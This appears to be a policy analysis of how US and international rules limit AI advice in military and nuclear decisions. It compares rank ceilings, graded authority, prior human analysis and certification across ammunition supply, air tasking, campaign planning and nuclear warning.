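Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy. The current version still appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent.

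The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a program that drafts a campaign plan. Targeting software is harder to classify, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out potential targets to an operator. If the Pentagon treated Maven and the guns it sends orders to as one weapon system, the directive would require realistic testing, a display that operators can readily understand, and certified operators. None of these requirements would apply if the Pentagon treated Maven as a separate planning tool. The three officials would not have to review Maven in either case, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

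The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, but even officials misdescribe it. In 2021 an Army colonel said that it required a person to authorise each engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official making a similar claim in 2026.

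Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes changing them to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct weapons at them without a person. That would cover Maven if an army ever removed the human approval between it and the gun. It would still leave out a tool that recommends a campaign plan for a general to approve.

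Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 was mainly about speed. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force, to write contracts that permit any lawful use, and to put new models into service within 30 days of public release. One of its projects, Agent Network, covers everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. The strategy set no limit on the rank of the people AI may advise.

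President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, came with a list of prohibited uses. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

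Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. He gave other officials the same deadline to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, where rules about advice would fit more naturally. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, but Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months.

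Congress has so far mostly told the Pentagon to write its own rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights two requirements in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Senior officials must form a steering committee to set policy on advanced AI, and the Pentagon must develop a standard way to assess the models it uses.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next year's act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that people be able to supervise systems, interrupt them and take them over by hand. The military would have to keep records of how software selected targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

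One clause in the draft would apply directly to AI advice. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement. The draft doesn't define those levels, so a general could argue that reading a two-page summary was enough. The rules would also take effect only if the final act includes them, and Congress had not yet passed that act when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared in December.

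### Who controls a nuclear decision?

Governments have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the US that year. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public promise by then.

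| Text | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Policy of the Biden administration |
| Framework issued with the 2024 memorandum | The same actions | Apparently rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
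| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not law |

Suppose an AI reports that missiles are on their way, and the president orders retaliation six minutes later. This satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision, even if the AI's report was the only information the president had. The 2022 wording, because it includes the word "informing", would also require a person to take part in producing that report. The public text of Trump's June memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although he also ordered a classified annex that might.

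A warning system can be very accurate and still give alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose one detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a second, equally accurate system using independent evidence also raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50 per cent.

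These numbers are invented, but they show why the US looks for confirmation from both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. If one AI interprets both and shows the president a single score, the two readings may no longer be independent. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. A rule that protected officers' ability to check the sensors directly would be more useful than a rule about who gives the final order.

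The Senate committee's draft would forbid AI to make the launch decision, but would allow its use in choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that use too, in a separate bill of 2 June. Targeting software could considerably shape a president's decision. If it produced three options for large strikes and none for a small one, the president would still make the choice, but only among large strikes.

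No government can check whether another is keeping these promises. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command bunker. A government that let inspectors in could install different software after they left.

### Promises between governments

International commitments on other military decisions are broader and weaker. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for AI, which it kept when it revised its strategy in 2024: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. They apply to planning tools as well as weapons, but each ally interprets them for itself, and they set no limits based on level of command.

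The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have lost support among governments. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the US but not China, endorsed a document that called for human control over nuclear decisions. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's principles, and neither the US nor China did. The principles include human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, but a country could follow all of them and still give its head of government an AI adviser on war.

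The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to these systems throughout their life. A year later the Assembly adopted a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states. They can help officials who want national rules argue for them, but the US and Russia, which have the most nuclear weapons, were among those that voted against the nuclear resolution.

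### What suppliers can forbid

The companies that make the models can set their own limits and change them. OpenAI's published policy banned military use until January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic's refusal to give up its two limits led to its dispute with the Pentagon. A judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, but a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can still buy from another company.

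Anthropic's two limits, on spying on Americans and on autonomous weapons, would not have kept AI advice away from a general, because a model that drafts a theatre campaign for officers to approve does not breach either one. OpenAI accepted a different kind of limit in February 2026. The company says its Pentagon contract bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can remove this limit by rewriting its policy in cases where only that policy requires human control.

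Trump's June memorandum makes suppliers' limits harder to enforce. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

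This protects a headquarters against a supplier that disapproves of a campaign and could otherwise switch off the planning software halfway through. It also helps guard against a supplier replacing a model overnight. But it means a company's main chance to impose a limit comes before it signs the contract. The memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt open-source models, which they can run without the developer's continuing consent.

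### Four decisions for testing a limit

A limit that works for one decision may be useless or harmful for another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two kinds of staff work in detail, and both are good cases for testing a limit. They left decisions at higher echelons to a separate paper, which was still forthcoming in July 2026.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's first example is keeping a corps's artillery supplied with ammunition. Staff forecast how much the guns will fire, collect reports of what each unit has left, order more, and plan the deliveries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. They propose that Maven plan routes as parcel companies do and keep an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander to approve.

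Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's other example is the 72-hour air tasking cycle, which can involve hundreds of targets a day. Staff spend the first 12 hours turning the commander's aims into guidance. Choosing and ranking targets takes 24 hours, and matching them to weapons, aircraft and crews takes 30, with some overlap. Writing the orders takes six more, and they go out 12 hours before the day's flying begins. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could do much of the scheduling and paperwork, but not replace people's judgement in planning the missions. In both examples, they found the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides.

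The other two tests involve decisions higher up the chain of command. In one, the combatant commander chooses between attacking at the river and landing on the coast. In the other, a head of government has perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond to a suspected nuclear attack.

### A ceiling by rank

The simplest limit would forbid AI advice above a chosen level of command. If an army set that limit at the corps, the corps could use AI software to order its shells, but the combatant commander and the head of government could not use AI advice.

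The ceiling would harm the air tasking cycle most, because the headquarters that runs it serves the whole theatre and so sits above the corps. Its staff would have to keep using spreadsheets and slides, which are hard to keep consistent between headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mixing up versions can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. But a brigade below the ceiling could still use AI to propose targets that an officer approves in seconds.

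Auditors could easily count licences and log-ins at senior headquarters. They would find it much harder to keep AI out of a minister's decision, because staff pass AI predictions up the chain in reports, and may do so without AI being cited as the source. A rule that also banned those reports would cut the minister off from most of the armed forces' intelligence.

A ceiling on AI advice would be most likely to fail in a crisis. If a headquarters has cut its staff because software does the work elsewhere, it won't have enough planners to work without the software. A tired officer could ask a colleague at the corps to run the question through Maven and send back the answer. The commander would then receive AI advice without the source documents or the warnings that appear on the screen.

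The case for a ceiling on AI advice is strongest for nuclear warnings, where a mistake could be irreversible. But a ceiling is poorly suited even to those, because software that filters noise from radar signals may make a false alarm less likely. The danger comes from letting the software's conclusion replace the evidence, which can happen at the radar station as well as in the head of government's office.

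### Authority graded by function and consequence

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes three grades of authority for AI (advise, recommend and orchestrate), which the military would assign by function, echelon and consequence. Scale AI would let software do more, sooner, in planning, logistics, battle management and combining intelligence. Lethal, politically sensitive and escalatory functions would require more human judgement and legal assurance.

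The paper doesn't define the grades. A natural reading is that software advises when it supplies facts and analysis, recommends when it ranks the options, and orchestrates when it directs agents or units within limits that a person has set. Applied to the four decisions, the grades might look like this:

| Decision | Highest sensible grade | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Resupplying a corps with ammunition | Orchestrate, for routine deliveries | Deciding which division gets scarce shells |
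| Air tasking cycle | Orchestrate for call signs and refuelling times, recommend for weapons and aircraft | Setting priorities and approving targets |
| Theatre campaign plan | Recommend on parts such as shipping, advise on the whole | Choosing the plan and the risks |
| Suspected nuclear attack | Advise, with each sensor's evidence shown separately | Judging whether the attack is real, and any response |

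This arrangement would allow the useful work that a ceiling forbids. But Scale AI's categories overlap on the most consequential tasks. A theatre campaign plan counts as planning, which the company thinks can take more automation sooner, but it is also lethal and politically sensitive. Battle management also falls into both categories, since it includes matching weapons to targets. Scale AI sells planning agents, so it would benefit if armies put these tasks in the more permissive category. It would be better to apply the stricter standard to tasks that fall into both.

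Sorting by function can also miss the consequences of a routine decision. Suppose the software sends most of the shells to the northern crossing because the roads there are better. The division in the south can no longer attack, so a program with authority only over deliveries has in effect chosen where the army will cross. An army could prevent this by requiring approval whenever a delivery plan would leave a unit unable to carry out its orders.

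An army can use technical controls to prevent an AI agent from sending orders, but no similar control separates advising from recommending. An officer can ask the software which option it would pick, and even a summary that describes one plan as risky and another as promising implicitly ranks them.

Under pressure, an air planner who must approve each of the software's pairings may approve them without properly checking them. The headquarters can detect this by recording how long planners spend on each approval and how often they change a pairing. It could then limit how many approvals one officer may give in an hour, but a commander who wants more strikes will be tempted to raise that limit.

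CSET recommended in 2025 that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use AI tools, and prepare to adjust those limits as risks change. A local commander can tell that a model tested in the desert is unreliable in a river valley. But CSET also warns that over-reliance is especially dangerous in extreme situations, when people accept more risk. The commander who can tighten the rules is therefore also the person most likely to loosen them at the wrong moment. Requiring the next headquarters up to approve any loosening would help, if there is time to ask.

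### Human analysis before AI advice

A procedure can limit AI's influence without restricting what the AI may do. One such rule would have planners write down their own view before seeing the software's answer. In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to improve meals with help from an AI. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation. People liked those designs least, which suggests that a busy staff would look for ways around them.

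The rule suits the theatre campaign plan. Three planners could each spend two days on the choice between the river and the coast, then compare their answers with the AI's. The commander would learn which concerns the AI had added or dropped.

For ammunition, the same rule would mostly waste time. A planner who works out 40 delivery routes by hand before opening the software will produce worse routes and delay the trucks. The human work that matters is the earlier count of shells in each unit, because the software can't correct a false report that looks plausible.

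The air tasking cycle falls between these two. If analysts spent five minutes forming their own view of each of 300 targets, the work would take 25 hours, or two and a half hours for a team of ten. That fits easily into the 24 hours now available for choosing and ranking targets. But if software cut that stage to two hours, this check would take longer than the stage itself. The headquarters would have to limit the check to the targets with the greatest risk to civilians, or give up some of the time it had saved.

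Software can record when a planner saved a written view and when they first opened the AI's answer. It can't show whether the planner had already asked a chatbot on another computer, or had typed a sentence just to get past the screen. An inspector could learn more by occasionally giving the staff a plan with a known error and checking whether they noted it in their written views.

Nobody can write an independent analysis during a nuclear alarm, so people have to do it in peacetime. A government could decide in advance what evidence it would need before treating a warning as real, such as separate detections by satellites and radar, and a plausible reason for an attack. During an alarm, officers would check the evidence against that list instead of relying on the AI's confidence score. The list could still be wrong, but its writers would have had months to consider it.

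### Certifying systems and their users

CSET's other recommendations resemble how armed forces handle aircraft. People who use AI tools in lethal operations would have to pass exams suited to their role. Units would need regular certification, and each would have a responsible AI officer to spread knowledge and report mishaps.

Certification works best for decisions that staffs make often and can check afterwards. If software gets 1 per cent of ammunition orders wrong, its chance of getting 300 in a row right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A run of 300 correct orders is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If ten artillery units each order ammunition daily, the corps can collect 300 results in a month. A combatant command that wrote three campaign plans a year would need a century to collect as many, even if someone could judge which plans were right.

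The air tasking cycle produces hundreds of results a day. The staff soon learn whether an aircraft met its tanker, but they may take months to learn that a building they struck was a school. A certificate based on the first kind of result should not cover the second. For nuclear warning, examiners have to use simulated attacks because nobody has a record of real ones. CSET cautions that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and a real attack might differ a great deal from the simulations.

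Examinations also tend to miss the most senior people whom AI influences. A captain who operates the software would have to qualify on it, but a general who only reads the results might not. An examiner also seems unlikely to fail a combatant commander in wartime, or a president at any time. Exercises could partly fill this gap. Scale AI suggests measuring how commanders perform when their systems degrade, and treating the result as part of a force's readiness to fight.

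Certificates are easy to audit, since an inspector can compare the version of the model in use with the version that passed, but they are also easy to waive. Under Hegseth's strategy, a new model should be in use within 30 days of its public release, the same amount of time the corps needed to test its ammunition orders. A certificate for the previous model would be little evidence about the new one. The Pentagon may also lack the staff to do the testing. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds in the same year that the Senate committee wanted to give the office this work.

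### Against an opponent without limits

Supporters of faster adoption argue that an army that limits its AI will lose to one that doesn't. CSIS, for example, writes that the US cannot learn through deliberation as fast as Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. The strength of this argument depends on how much delay a limit adds and what an opponent could do in that time.

The pressure to use AI is strongest for ammunition and air tasking. If the enemy can redirect its air force in one day and the theatre headquarters needs three, the enemy can move its most important units before the bombers arrive. A ceiling that barred AI from this headquarters and left its staff with spreadsheets would probably not last through the first weeks of a serious war. Graded authority might last, because software could still do the scheduling while people spent their time on the riskiest targets.

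Speed matters less for a theatre campaign plan, because mobilising troops and moving ships takes weeks anyway. Two days of human analysis in two weeks of planning is a modest delay, and an opponent who skips it may only reach a bad plan sooner. Once the campaign begins, commanders may have to revise the plan in hours, and they would soon ignore a rule that requires two days of analysis for every revision. A rule that requires a short written opinion from two planners would be easier to keep following.

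Certification has a different drawback, which is delay. If testing takes six months and a better model appears every three, the army will always fight with software about two releases old. An opponent who uses each new model at once gets its improvements first, but also discovers its faults in battle, where the other side may be able to exploit them. If testers kept a large set of past cases ready, they could run a new model through them in days, which would reduce the delay without giving up the test.

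Limits on AI in nuclear decisions are the easiest for a country to keep on its own. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it gains little by using software to speed up its decision. Restraint also avoids the risk of starting a war over a false alarm, whatever Russia or China does. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike has more reason to automate its response, and a promise that nobody can verify may not stop it.
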